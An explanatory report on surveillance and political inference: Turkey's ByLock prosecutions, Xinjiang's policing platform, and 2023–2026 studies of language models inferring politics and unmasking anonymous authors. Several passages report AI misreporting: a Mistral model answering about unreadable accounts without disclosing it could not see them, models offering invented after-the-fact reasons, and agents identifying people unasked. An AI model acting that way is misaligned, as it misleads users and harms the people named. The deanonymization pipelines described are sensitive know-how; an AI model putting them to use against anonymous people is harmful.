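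The offence required more than a connection with the movement. A person had to know of its violent aims, share them and have a place in its hierarchy. The Turkish courts had never explained how using an app, whatever a person did with it, showed any of this. The European Court of Human Rights found that their reasoning was circular and had created "an almost automatic presumption of guilt", which was nearly impossible to rebut. On 26 September 2023 the court held by 11 votes to 6 that Turkey had violated Article 7.

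The court also found that the trial had been unfair. The teacher had seen the police reports about him but not the raw data behind them, which might have helped him challenge the claim that only members used ByLock. The court accepted that there could be good reasons to withhold such data. But the Turkish judges should then have examined its reliability especially carefully and explained why he couldn't have it, and they did neither. The court also found that using his union and association memberships against him violated his freedom of association.

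Under the ruling, prosecutors can still use phone records as evidence, but they can't rely on the behaviour of some users to prove the intentions of all of them.

The European Court of Human Rights' public summary, *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023), put the number of similar applications at about 8,500. The court called the problem systemic and told Turkey to deal with it beyond this one case. But the court can't overturn a national conviction, and the politicians and courts that would have to act have mostly resisted. Euronews (2023) reported that Turkey's justice minister called it "unacceptable" for the court to examine evidence that Turkish judges had found sufficient. The pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah complains in *Türkiye criticizes ECtHR for overstepping authority in FETÖ ruling* that the court disregarded the evidence tying the app to the movement. This is wrong, because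 the judgment describes that evidence at length and partly accepts it.

A court in Kayseri retried the teacher, convicted him again in September 2024 and imposed the same sentence. Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025) reports that the European Court later ruled against Turkey again, finding that it had denied a fair trial to another 239 people by treating ByLock as decisive evidence.

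### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

From about 2016, police in Xinjiang built up the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records on the region's residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Its main targets have been Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, and the authorities didn't need to persuade a court before acting against them. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examines the mobile app that officials used to send information to the platform and receive instructions from it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app and had Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineer it.

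The app listed 36 types of people who deserved attention. Some were defined by religious activity, such as going on pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission or collecting money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others covered people who had returned from abroad or had little to do with their neighbours. Officials also checked phones for 51 internet tools that the authorities considered suspicious, including VPNs, WhatsApp and Telegram. Human Rights Watch pointed out that much of this behaviour was lawful.

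If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, the app could flag it and send an official to ask why. The official then chose an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances or building work, and could recommend further investigation if the answer was unsatisfactory. The platform could also send officials to investigate someone who was using a phone registered to another person. These simple if-then rules were in use well before Chinese agencies were known to use large language models.

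People the platform flagged could be detained, not just visited. In one week of June 2017, it identified 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang, according to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the bulletin called education and training, and criminally detained another 706. The first group went to camps without a trial. Unlike the teacher in Turkey, who could at least read the reports against him, they had no charge to answer and no chance to ask which record had put them on the list.

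The app shows what officials collected and some of what triggered an investigation. It doesn't show how the software on police servers weighed the records, so outsiders can't tell how far detentions depended on the platform's output and how far on local officials' judgment. China says it was fighting terrorism and extremism, that the camps were vocational training centres and that the leaked documents are fabricated. OHCHR concluded in 2022 that the detentions were arbitrary and might amount to crimes against humanity.

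## 2023 to 2026: language models infer political views from ordinary posts

The purges in Turkey and Xinjiang relied mostly on records that a computer could check against a list. Ordinary writing was harder to use until about 2023, when large language models made it easier. They can predict which party a person supports from comments about religion, cars or health, without being trained for the task. In a test published in March 2026, a model correctly identified the party of about 80% of Reddit users, but the test included only people who clearly supported one of two American parties.

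### Why the models need no labelled examples

Older classifiers learned from labelled examples which words went with which party. Language models are instead trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, including news and forum threads. To predict well, a model has to learn which opinions, tastes and phrases tend to occur together. People who write about electric cars or the minimum wage often mention their politics nearby, so the model learns to link those topics to political views without labels.

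An investigator can give a language model a text and ask which party its author probably supports. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model gets no examples of the task. It removes the need for a new set of labelled people for each new question or country, which had limited earlier work.

But checking how often the answers are right still requires a group of people whose politics are already known. The older methods needed such a group to build the classifier, and an official could use some of its members to test it. A language model doesn't need one, so an official can get an answer about everyone in a database without ever finding out how many of the answers are wrong.

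### Personal details from old Reddit comments

An early demonstration, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), tested nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The models had to infer each user's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth, but not their politics. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had the right answer as its top guess 85.5% of the time and among its top three guesses 95.2% of the time.

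Small clues were often enough to infer personal details. In one illustrative comment, a commuter complains about getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

The answers counted as correct were also inferences. The researchers read each profile, wrote down what they concluded, and kept the conclusions they were at least fairly certain of. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers and leaves out details those readers couldn't work out. Unlike the models, the readers could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from.

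For surveillance, saving labour may matter more than accuracy. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading and labelling the profiles. They estimated that the models did such work 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost, which would reduce the time to about half an hour. The comments dated from 2012 to early 2016, so some were about eleven years old when GPT-4 processed them.

### Politicians' tweets in eleven countries

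Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, tested whether GPT-4 could name a politician's party from a single tweet posted in the two months before an election. The American test had 500 tweets, half from each party. The table compares GPT-4 with people and with two classifiers trained on 5,000 labelled tweets from each party.

| Who or what named the party | Correct |
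|---|---|
| GPT-4, with no labelled examples | 93.4% |
| Three political experts, by majority vote | 86.0% |
| Ten paid online workers, most common answer | 85.4% |
| The same experts, on average | 83.0% |
| BERT, a smaller language model trained on labelled tweets | 80.8% |
| A classifier that counts words | 79.2% |

GPT-4 did especially well on tweets whose meaning depended on context. One tweet complained that the vice president had held a "superspreader event" and that Donald Trump had one planned for the next day. Both trained classifiers got the author's party wrong, although a human reader would know that a Republican was unlikely to describe a Trump rally that way. Another tweet praised people with Down syndrome. Most of the experts and online workers guessed that a Democrat had written it. GPT-4 correctly answered Republican and, when asked why, mentioned the party's opposition to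 abortion. Törnberg cautions that such explanations may be after-the-fact rationalisations.

Politicians are easy to classify because they tweet partly to show which side they are on. Cohen and Ruths's classifier had done much better on politicians than on ordinary users. Some of these public tweets may also have been in GPT-4's training data. Törnberg ran a supplementary check on randomly selected users, but the main results are all for politicians.

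The study also covered ten other countries, generally in the local language. GPT-4 was less accurate in all of them than in the United States. It still did better than the trained classifiers, though not always by a statistically significant margin. It did worst in Sweden, where politicians on Twitter mostly write about personal matters. Language doesn't seem to fully explain the lower accuracy, because GPT-4 did better in Turkey and Poland than in the United Kingdom.

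Törnberg used only the two largest parties in each country. The results therefore don't show how well a model could choose among the seven or eight parties in a parliament like Sweden's, where several may use similar language.

### Debaters and Reddit users

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* comes closer to testing whether everyday conversation reveals people's political alignment. One of its samples consisted of 3,511 users of the website Debate.org who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. They had written 22,265 arguments in debates on 23 topics. The full collection of debates ran from 2007 to 2018.

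Reddit users don't state a party on their profiles, so the researchers inferred it from the communities where users took part. They picked 1,000 people whose comments in r/Conservative had a positive average score from other users' votes, and 1,000 more from r/democrats. They then collected up to 100 recent comments by each person and removed everything posted in those two forums, because those comments would have made the task too easy. This left 1,992 people. They then merged each person's comments in each forum into one text, which produced 45,960 texts.

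Two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, had to choose a party for each text and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. On single texts, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.647 for Debate.org and 0.624 for Reddit, while Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. These scores average the results for the two parties, so chance is about 0.5.

A single text is therefore weak evidence, but GPT-4o's confidence ratings were useful for judging its guesses. Guesses with the lowest rating were about as good as a coin toss, while those with the highest scored above 0.8.

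### Three ways of combining the guesses

The researchers judged each person by combining the model's guesses about all of that person's texts. For example, the model might classify one text as Republican with confidence 5 and two others as Democratic with confidence 2 each.

- A majority vote ignores confidence. The result is Democratic, by two texts to one.
- The confidence-weighted method adds up the ratings on each side. The result is Republican, by 5 to 4.
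- The maximum-confidence method holds a vote among only the texts with the person's highest rating. Only the text rated 5 counts, so the result is again Republican.

If the two Democratic guesses each had a confidence of 3, the weighted method would switch to Democratic, by 6 to 5, but the maximum-confidence method would still give Republican. The maximum-confidence method scored highest of the three in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, website and type of text. The table gives GPT-4o's F1 scores.

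| What GPT-4o had to judge | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text on any topic | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One text on a non-political topic | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| A person's non-political texts, weighted by confidence | 0.682 | 0.772 |
| A person's non-political texts, most confident only | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A person's political texts, most confident only | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Combining helped much more on Reddit, probably because there were more texts to choose from. The average Reddit user had about 21 non-political texts, while the average debater had about five. On Reddit, the maximum-confidence method discarded nearly nine-tenths of the texts, leaving only two or three per person. Someone who writes in many places gives the model more chances to find a revealing text, even if most of their texts reveal nothing.

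To compare GPT-4o with older classifiers, the researchers also ran it on a fifth of the data at a time. Its score for non-political Reddit texts fell from 0.799 to 0.689, apparently because it had fewer texts from each person.

### Revealing topics and words

On Debate.org, GPT-4o inferred people's political views almost as well from their arguments about religion (a score of 0.742) as from their arguments about politics (0.750). Science (0.698) and health (0.687) were also fairly informative, while sport, music, fashion and films were much less so. The ranking of topics was similar for both models and, to a lesser extent, on both websites. Topics tended to be more revealing if people discussed them in language close to that of political debate, or if the people who discussed them also took part in political debates.

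The researchers also looked for words associated with confident guesses. Within each category, they averaged the model's confidence across all the texts containing a given word. "Tax", "abortion" and "climate" had high averages, as did "Tesla" in conversations about cars and "Taylor Swift" in conversations about music. Words like "penny", "foods" and "car" had low averages.

Democrats used some of the revealing words, including "Taylor Swift" and "EV", much more often than Republicans did, and an older classifier could use that difference. But both sides used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so counting these words doesn't help much. The model presumably used what people wrote about these topics. The averages can't prove that any particular word caused a guess, since a comment that mentions Taylor Swift may also mention Donald Trump.

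### How non-political the conversations were

The 0.799 figure is for "non-political" Reddit texts, but that category included some political forums. GPT-4o sorted the forums into topics using their descriptions, and the researchers counted every topic except politics as non-political, which left in r/MarchAgainstNazis, r/AskLibertarians and r/FOXNEWS. The researchers also selected the users in September 2024, less than two months before a presidential election, when politics was probably coming up in many other conversations.

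The researchers checked for this by training a classifier to remove texts that looked political and applying it to half of the users. GPT-4o scored 0.722 on the remaining Reddit texts and 0.670 on those from Debate.org, close to the original Debate.org score of 0.685. The researchers conclude that the finding is robust. GPT-4o was still well above chance, but on Reddit a substantial part of its advantage over guessing seems to have come from political remarks in supposedly non-political places. The Reddit filter also wasn't very good, with an F1 score of 0.673, so some political texts probably remained.

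### Older classifiers and human readers

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* states in its abstract that language models significantly outperform traditional machine learning, but the size of the advantage depends on the comparison. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the best older classifier on single non-political Reddit texts (0.606 against 0.579) and when both used a majority vote to judge people (0.642 against 0.619). Its lead was much bigger on single political texts (0.776 against 0.659).

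GPT-4o pulled further ahead on non-political texts, to about 0.69, when the researchers used its confidence ratings. They didn't do the same for the older classifiers because, they said, these produce no confidence scores. But some of them do, including logistic regression, which estimates a probability for each answer, as in the Facebook study by Kosinski and colleagues. Using those probabilities as confidence ratings might have narrowed the gap.

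GPT-4o did slightly better than the older classifiers, even though they had trained on four-fifths of the labelled texts and it had trained on none. This makes it far more useful to an authority that has no labelled examples.

Five of the study's researchers also read 50 comments from r/Conservative and r/democrats and guessed each writer's party. They were right 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. This checked whether taking part in one of these forums is a reasonable sign of someone's party, and it suggests that a few of the labels were wrong. It doesn't show that people do better than GPT-4o, because the researchers read comments from the partisan forums and GPT-4o did not.

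### What the score would mean for other people

Everyone in the study was a partisan. The debaters had announced their party, and the Reddit users had won approval in a forum devoted to a party. The study didn't include the less political majority, who are harder to classify.

The groups were also about equal in size. Precision would be far lower in a search for a small minority of dissidents, even if they were as easy to recognise as Democrats on Reddit. There is no particular reason to believe they are.

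The models also had no option to leave a person unclassified. Törnberg told GPT-4 to make its best guess if a tweet contained too little information, and the Debate.org and Reddit experiment required a choice between two parties. A model would still have assigned one of the two to a supporter of a third party or someone with no interest in politics. An official could ignore guesses with low confidence, but the Debate.org and Reddit experiment included no people without a party, so it doesn't show how often a model would be confidently wrong about them.

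GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and companies have since released much stronger models. Staab and colleagues found that bigger models were better at inferring personal details. The smallest version of Llama 2 got 51% right and the largest got 66%. Current models would probably beat the 2024 scores, but by how much is unclear, since some texts contain no political information. Törnberg found many such texts even among politicians' tweets, such as birthday wishes to their staff.

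### Posts from before 2006

In *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, several newer than GPT-4o, on a much older archive of 77,854 posts that other researchers had downloaded from the forum politics.com by 2006. Many of the 408 users had stated their political affiliation, so the archive allows a test of retroactive inference by models that appeared nearly twenty years after the posts.

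The models had to classify 200 posts as left or right. Given only the post, they were correct between 34% and 42.5% of the time. When the researchers added a language model's summary of the author's other posts, accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 74%, depending on the model.

The size of this improvement is hard to interpret, because tossing a coin should get about half of such questions right. One possible reason for the low scores is that the test included people on neither the left nor the right. Sucu and colleagues say they kept only users on the left or right, which left 257 people, but their breakdown by affiliation has only 184 such people. Adding the 73 centrists, independents, libertarians and Greens gives exactly 257. If posts by those 73 remained in the test, neither "left" nor "right" could have been a correct answer for them. The models may also have given some answers that the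 researchers couldn't count as either side.

The summaries included a guess at the author's political leaning, which the models could repeat for each post, so the higher scores are better read as measuring how well models judge a person from a collection of posts. Like the Reddit results, they suggest that a person's record is a better guide to their politics than any one remark. Summaries based on political posts worked better than those based on randomly chosen posts, and ten to twenty political posts were enough for close to the best results.

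A 2008 method that looked at which users quoted each other had worked about as well as the language models on the same archive. Sucu and colleagues report that it was right about 68% of the time. Only two of the seven models did better.

### Usernames, profiles and follows

Some models can now look up a person's account themselves. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models with web access only usernames on X, formerly Twitter, and asked for each owner's age, gender, social class and politics. The models could find and use posts, replies, profile descriptions and profile pictures.

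The main test used the accounts of 1,384 people, almost all living in Europe or North America, who had answered a survey in 2018 and placed themselves on a political scale. Their accounts are a better guide to ordinary users than those of politicians or forum partisans. The models inferred politics less accurately than any other trait. OpenAI's o3 correctly classified no more than half of the people as liberal, moderate or conservative. GPT-4o did better, but it was significantly less accurate for conservatives than for liberals and moderates.

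Alizadeh and colleagues consider scores above 50% well above chance, since random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time. That may be too low a baseline, because they had merged the "somewhat liberal" and "somewhat conservative" participants with the moderates, and this group probably included most people. If so, always answering "moderate" might have scored more than 50%. Some participants could also have changed their minds between 2018 and the test, and the researchers would have counted a correct guess about their current politics as an error.

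The researchers also set up 48 fictional accounts to test which parts of a profile the models relied on. GPT-4o wrote the posts, and the researchers had some of the accounts follow news outlets and commentators that matched their assigned politics. X suspended 21 of the accounts, leaving 27. The models generally did somewhat better on accounts that followed others, mostly for age and gender, but the sample was far too small for firm conclusions.

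The models also answered the questions about suspended accounts, whose posts were no longer visible and which showed only a name and a picture. Their accuracy on politics was about the same as for the accounts they could read, so they may have been guessing from names and faces in both cases. A model from the company Mistral also answered, mostly wrongly, and didn't disclose that it couldn't access individual accounts until the researchers asked it to explain. An official who saw only the answers couldn't tell which ones came from a person's posts.

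### Groups, locations and phone records

Membership of an online group can reveal things that a member's posts don't. In the study by Staab and colleagues, human readers could work out 51 personal details only because they saw the names of the forums, such as one for residents of Houston. The researchers who studied Reddit users considered approval in r/Conservative or r/democrats strong enough evidence of a user's politics to use as the correct answer. But neither study tested how well a model could infer someone's politics from a list of their groups alone.

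The evidence on location and phone metadata is weaker still. None of these five studies gave a language model a person's movements or call records. Earlier work on phone data by de Montjoye and colleagues showed how easily a few data points can identify a person, but not what that person believes. A language model could presumably turn a year of locations into a readable account of someone's habits, including regular visits to a mosque or a union office. It would still have to guess why the person went there, and the Turkish cases show how badly officials can get this wrong.

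### Opponents of a government and secret members

A model that can tell Democrats from Republicans may not identify opponents of an authoritarian government as accurately. Many Americans are happy to mention which party they vote for. Opposing an authoritarian government is riskier, so people who do it have reasons to say nothing, use irony or pretend to be loyal.

One study did try to separate a government's supporters from its opponents. In *Predicting content-based political inclinations of Iranian Twitter users*, Rahmati, Tavan and Keyvanrad (2023) of Malek-Ashtar University of Technology in Tehran collected 123,591 tweets by 106 Iranians and sorted the accounts into "sympathizers and opponents" of the Islamic Republic. They then trained a classifier on 62 of the accounts and tested it on the other 44. This was the older approach of training on labelled examples, although it used a small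 language model to represent the text.

The classifier labelled each tweet, then gave each person the more common label among their tweets. It classified 41 of the 44 people (93%) correctly, even though it was correct on only about 77% of individual tweets. It mislabelled one sympathizer as an opponent and two opponents as sympathizers.

These results provide little evidence about hidden dissent. The researchers chose the accounts by hand, starting with politicians and adding celebrities and others whose views were obvious from their tweets. The sample contained nobody who was undecided, apolitical or careful about what they posted. An official could have sorted the people in it by reading a few of their posts, which is essentially how the researchers labelled them. Half of the 44 people also came from the data set aside for developing the classifier, so they weren't an entirely independent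 test.

Secret membership is harder to test for than dissent, because a sympathiser who never joined may write exactly like a member. None of these studies attempted to tell the two apart. To do so, researchers would need independently confirmed secret members and a comparison group of similar people who had certainly never joined. Court convictions wouldn't be good enough, because a model trained or tested on Turkey's ByLock convictions, for example, could score highly by reproducing the courts' assumptions, including their mistakes. Members who have confessed or left written records would be better, but they may differ from those who stayed hidden.

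## 2026: language models link anonymous writing to named people

Guessing the politics of an anonymous account is of little use to the authorities until they know whose account it is. Identifying the owner used to take a technical slip by the user or a lot of work by a skilled investigator. In 2026 researchers showed that language models can often identify people from their writing, for a few dollars per person or less. A model can match the personal details in someone's posts to a public profile, or recognise the author of a single text without looking anything up. Both methods work much better on people who have written a lot online, and none of the studies below tested them on political dissidents.

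### Four stages of a match

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the whole process of matching an account to a person. Earlier systems had automated only part of it. One example they describe is AutoProfiler, a 2025 system that used four cooperating language-model agents (programs that carry out a task in several steps) to extract personal details from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. Its developers still searched LinkedIn by hand to find people who matched those details.

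The new method follows the same logic as Narayanan and Shmatikov's matching of Netflix ratings, but it starts from ordinary posts instead of a table. It has four stages, called extract, search, reason and calibrate. In the extract stage, a language model summarises what a person's posts reveal about them, such as a city, a job or a hobby. The search stage converts each summary into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and finds the candidates whose numbers are closest to the target's. In the reason stage, a more capable model compares the target with these candidates and picks the most likely match. The calibrate stage gives each match a confidence score, and the user discards matches below some cut-off.

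The paper illustrates why this works with an invented profile of a paediatric nurse in a small Canadian city who keeps pythons, brews mead and votes for the New Democratic Party. Many people fit each detail, but probably only one person fits them all. The vote is only one of the clues used for matching, but anyone who makes the match also learns how a named person votes.

A higher cut-off gives fewer matches and fewer mistakes. Researchers therefore set it to reach a chosen precision, such as 99%, and report the recall at that level.

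### Agents with a search engine

In a simpler first test, Lermen and colleagues gave an agent a description of a person and let it search the web. They tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed names, account names and personal links from the descriptions. The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, a precision of 90%. For nearly all the others, it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

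The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. It named 13 of 25 academics correctly and 5 incorrectly. Of 36 people who had posted on a forum about software careers, it named 9 correctly and 1 incorrectly. It probably named so few because their posts were mostly general talk about software.

These people were easy to identify because they weren't hiding who they were: they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and the edited descriptions still included employers, universities and the names of colleagues. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. For ethical reasons, they didn't try to identify anyone on Hacker News or Reddit who was actually anonymous.

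In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about AI use with professionals who had been promised a degree of anonymity, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that discussed published work. An agent searched for the publications and found the right ones for six of the 24. Each interview took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. A paper with several authors only narrows down who the interviewee is, but some of the six had described a thesis, which has a single author.

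Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts. It called the removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". However, the script for interviews with the general workforce had included a statement that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

Lermen and colleagues later ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It gave names for 11, and they judged nine to be right. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. In all three studies, the researchers had to judge for themselves whether a match was right, since nobody outside Anthropic had a list of the participants. The 3.4% is probably a better guide to the risk for ordinary professionals than the 67% on Hacker News, because most of the interviewees hadn't published anything that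 described them.

To have known answers to check against, Wen and Li had a language model write 822 fictional interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves by name on Reddit. They tested 15 combinations of models and settings, some with web search and some without. The best five each correctly named between 47% and 48% of the people.

Names that the models marked as high confidence were much more likely to be right. For six of the strongest combinations, only 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the high-confidence ones. The main obstacle was finding the right web page. Once a page naming the person appeared in the search results, the models identified the person 91% of the time. When a model had the right name in its results but gave a different answer, it usually named another specific person, who would then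 be wrongly suspected.

With web search turned off, three of the models still named between 15% and 28% of the people. They had apparently learned enough about these people in training to recognise them from a description. Models are more likely to have learned this much about people who seek publicity, as many in the sample did. Wen and Li warn against treating their figures as the risk to the general population.

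### From LinkedIn to Hacker News

An official may also start with a named person and look for that person's anonymous account. Lermen and colleagues tested this by searching about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. At 99% precision, the full method had a recall of 45.1%, compared with 0.1% for their adaptation of the Netflix method. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning stage, since summaries and search alone reached 4.4%.

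The 45.1% recall is uncertain. At 99% precision, the system can make only four or five mistakes in about 450 matches, so one or two additional high-confidence mistakes can change the cut-off and the recall considerably. The paper's analysis of how recall varies with the number of candidates gives 33.0% recall at the same precision and with about the same number of accounts.

The comparison with the older method also overstates the language models' advantage. That method was designed for film ratings, but here it had to use a list of 332 attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages. The gap was much smaller on the Netflix data, where *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports that language-model agents recovered 79.2% of identities when they had the fewest clues, compared with 56.0% for the older method. It also reports that agents sometimes linked records to people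 during ordinary analysis, without being asked to identify anyone.

Lermen and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on 9,781 people who discussed films on Reddit. They tried to match each person's comments in the main film forum to their comments in five smaller ones. Both methods received the same films, ratings and dates, which a language model had extracted from the comments. The new method still did better, but its recall was only 2.8% at 99% precision. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

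### An old account and a new one

The test that matters most for retroactive inference measured whether models could connect posts by the same person from different periods. Lermen and colleagues chose Reddit users with at least three years of activity and at least 200 comments. They divided each person's comments into an earlier and a later set, each with at least 100 comments, and discarded a year of comments in between. The gap prevented the system from matching people by the news or personal events they were discussing at the time.

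The system had to match the earlier comments of 5,000 people to later comments by the same person, choosing from 10,000 sets of later comments, half of them by other people. The older method used for comparison relied only on the list of forums where each person had posted.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, using lists of forums | 0.4% | 0.2% |
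| Language-model summaries and search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| The same, with a model choosing among the 15 closest candidates | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| The same, with a model also ranking the matches by plausibility | 67.3% | 38.4% |

At the stricter cut-off, the full system linked about 1,900 of the 5,000 people correctly and made about 20 mistakes. At the looser one, it linked nearly 3,400 and made about 370 mistakes.

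The last step, ranking the proposed matches, made a big difference. A model ranks them by repeatedly comparing two and deciding which is more plausible. This requires a large batch of targets, so it is of no use to a stalker looking for one person, but it would suit a government that wants to search thousands of accounts.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to linking an abandoned account to its replacement. Suppose someone criticised the government for years under a pseudonym, stopped when it became more repressive, and later opened an account in their own name. If the system links the two accounts, it attaches their name to the old criticism, even though the newer posts contain nothing political.

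Still, linking two halves of one account is easier than linking two separate accounts. The people in the test had no reason to change their habits after the gap, and most probably stayed in many of the same forums. Someone opening a new account for safety might avoid their old topics, or at least stop mentioning their job and city. All the users in the test had also left hundreds of comments.

Real searches would also involve more candidates. Recall fell steadily as Lermen and colleagues added candidates, and they estimate that it would be about 35% at 90% precision with a million candidates. They extrapolated this figure from tests with at most 10,000 candidates, and they advise readers to allow a wide margin of error.

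### When most people have no match

Nearly all the results so far assume the person is in the database. But the author of an anonymous post may have no LinkedIn profile, no second account and no public writing, in which case a system can only be right by giving no answer.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people searched for who have a match in the database. Among people with a match, T is the share the system matches correctly, and M is the share it matches to the wrong person. Among people without a match, F is the share it matches to someone.

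A hypothetical system has T = 0.4, M = 0.02 and F = 0.01. If everyone has a match, π is 1 and precision is 0.4 / 0.42, or about 95%.

Suppose officials use the system on 10,000 anonymous accounts, and only 100 of the owners are in the database, so π is 0.01. The system names 40 of the 100 correctly and 2 incorrectly. It also wrongly names somebody for 1% of the other 9,900 accounts (F), which adds 99 mistakes. The officials get 141 names, of which 40 are right, so precision is about 28%. To raise it to 90%, they would have to reduce F from one in 100 to about one in 4,000.

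This is the base rate problem again, but here the base rate is the share of people who have a match instead of the share who are dissidents.

Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic about their own method. They report that a simpler version, without the final ranking, would have a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. By their formula, F would have to be no more than about one in a million. They tested only about 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure such a low rate. Their result must depend on the system making no false matches in that group at the cut-off they used. If F were actually one in 10,000, a test of that size would still find no false matches more often than not, but precision in the real search would be about 8%.

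They also argue that their tests probably overstate recall, but that the rate of false matches should carry over to ordinary people, because a cautious system that finds little evidence will give no answer. Even if they are right, precision would be lower, because it depends on recall. If T in the example were 0.2 instead of 0.4, precision would drop from 28% to about 17%. F may also be higher when the candidates have a lot in common, as members of a small exile community do.

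The models had probably seen Reddit and Hacker News posts in training, so some matches may have relied on memory, which is another weakness of the tests that is hard to avoid. Lermen and colleagues point out that giving the models more time to reason improved the results, which memory alone wouldn't explain. For someone who posts on a site that AI companies use for training, it makes little difference whether a model identified them through memory or reasoning.

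### Stylometry before language models

Stylometry looks at how people write, while the methods above depend mainly on what they write about. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a study of essays of disputed authorship in *The Federalist*, a series written in 1787 and 1788 to support the US Constitution. They compared how often Alexander Hamilton and James Madison used common words such as "upon", and concluded that Madison had written the disputed essays. Common words are useful for this because writers use them without thinking and need them for any subject.

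Mosteller and Wallace had only two main candidates and long samples from both. Later researchers usually worked with at most a few hundred authors. In 2012 Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the Netflix study, and other researchers tested a program on about 100,000 blogs. It named the right author about 20% of the time, compared with one time in 100,000 for a random guess.

Unlike these programs, language models can name an author without being given a list of candidates or any writing samples. *Truesight*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this ability, too, comes from training to predict the next word. An economist and a teenager would continue the same sentence differently, so a model can predict the next word better if it can tell who is writing. A model trained on thousands of pages by one economist may learn to recognise that person's writing.

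### Kelsey Piper's unpublished drafts

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 125 words from an unpublished column about political television. The model named Piper as the most likely author, while ChatGPT and Google's Gemini named other bloggers. In The Argument article *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper reports that a friend got the same result on another computer, which makes it unlikely that account information revealed the author.

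Opus 4.7 also recognised Piper from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. The application essay matters most here because it suggests a model can sometimes recognise a writer from work they did long before becoming well known. But the essay was about competitive debating, which Piper has mentioned in public, so the subject may have helped the model identify her.

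Other writers repeated the test. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel and from an even shorter passage of a eulogy. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its journalist Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from a book he published in 2019. This is weaker evidence, because the model may have been trained on the book.

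Another prolific blogger found that models from three companies could name who wrote three short unpublished passages, but none could do so for any of four college application drafts from 2003. The blogger's style had probably changed too much. An old anonymous text may therefore be safer than a recent one, although Piper's essay shows that age alone doesn't protect it.

Opus 4.7 also failed to identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names. Given messages that one friend had posted in a private chat group, it wrongly named Piper and another member of the group. Piper attributes this to people picking up writing habits from those around them. In a political investigation, a mistake like this could be worse than a random one, because the wrongly named person would already have friends who looked suspicious.

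One reader of Piper's article suggested that the model might have learned that Piper likes to play this guessing game, and so offered the name too readily. The test can't rule this out. The models also explain their answers badly. Claude gave as a reason that effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement associated with Piper, famously love the film in the review, but Piper doubts that they do. Piper thinks the models make up such reasons afterwards. An official who asked why a model had named someone might get a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model chose the name.

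Results also varied between versions of the same model. The LessWrong post *Claude doesn't know who you are* describes a minor blogger whom Opus 4.7 had often identified. Opus 4.8 refused more often and never named the blogger correctly. Some readers thought Anthropic had trained the model to hold back, and others thought it had become worse at the task. One reader found that Opus 4.8 failed on a text that Opus 4.7 had recognised. Opus 4.8 had earlier succeeded on another text of 500 words.

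### Thousands of texts

These informal tests involved a few well-known writers, who were more likely to report a surprising success than a dull failure. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on 18,677 texts. The models saw one text at a time and couldn't search the web. The researchers used texts that had never been public or had only recently appeared online, so that the models couldn't simply remember who had written them.

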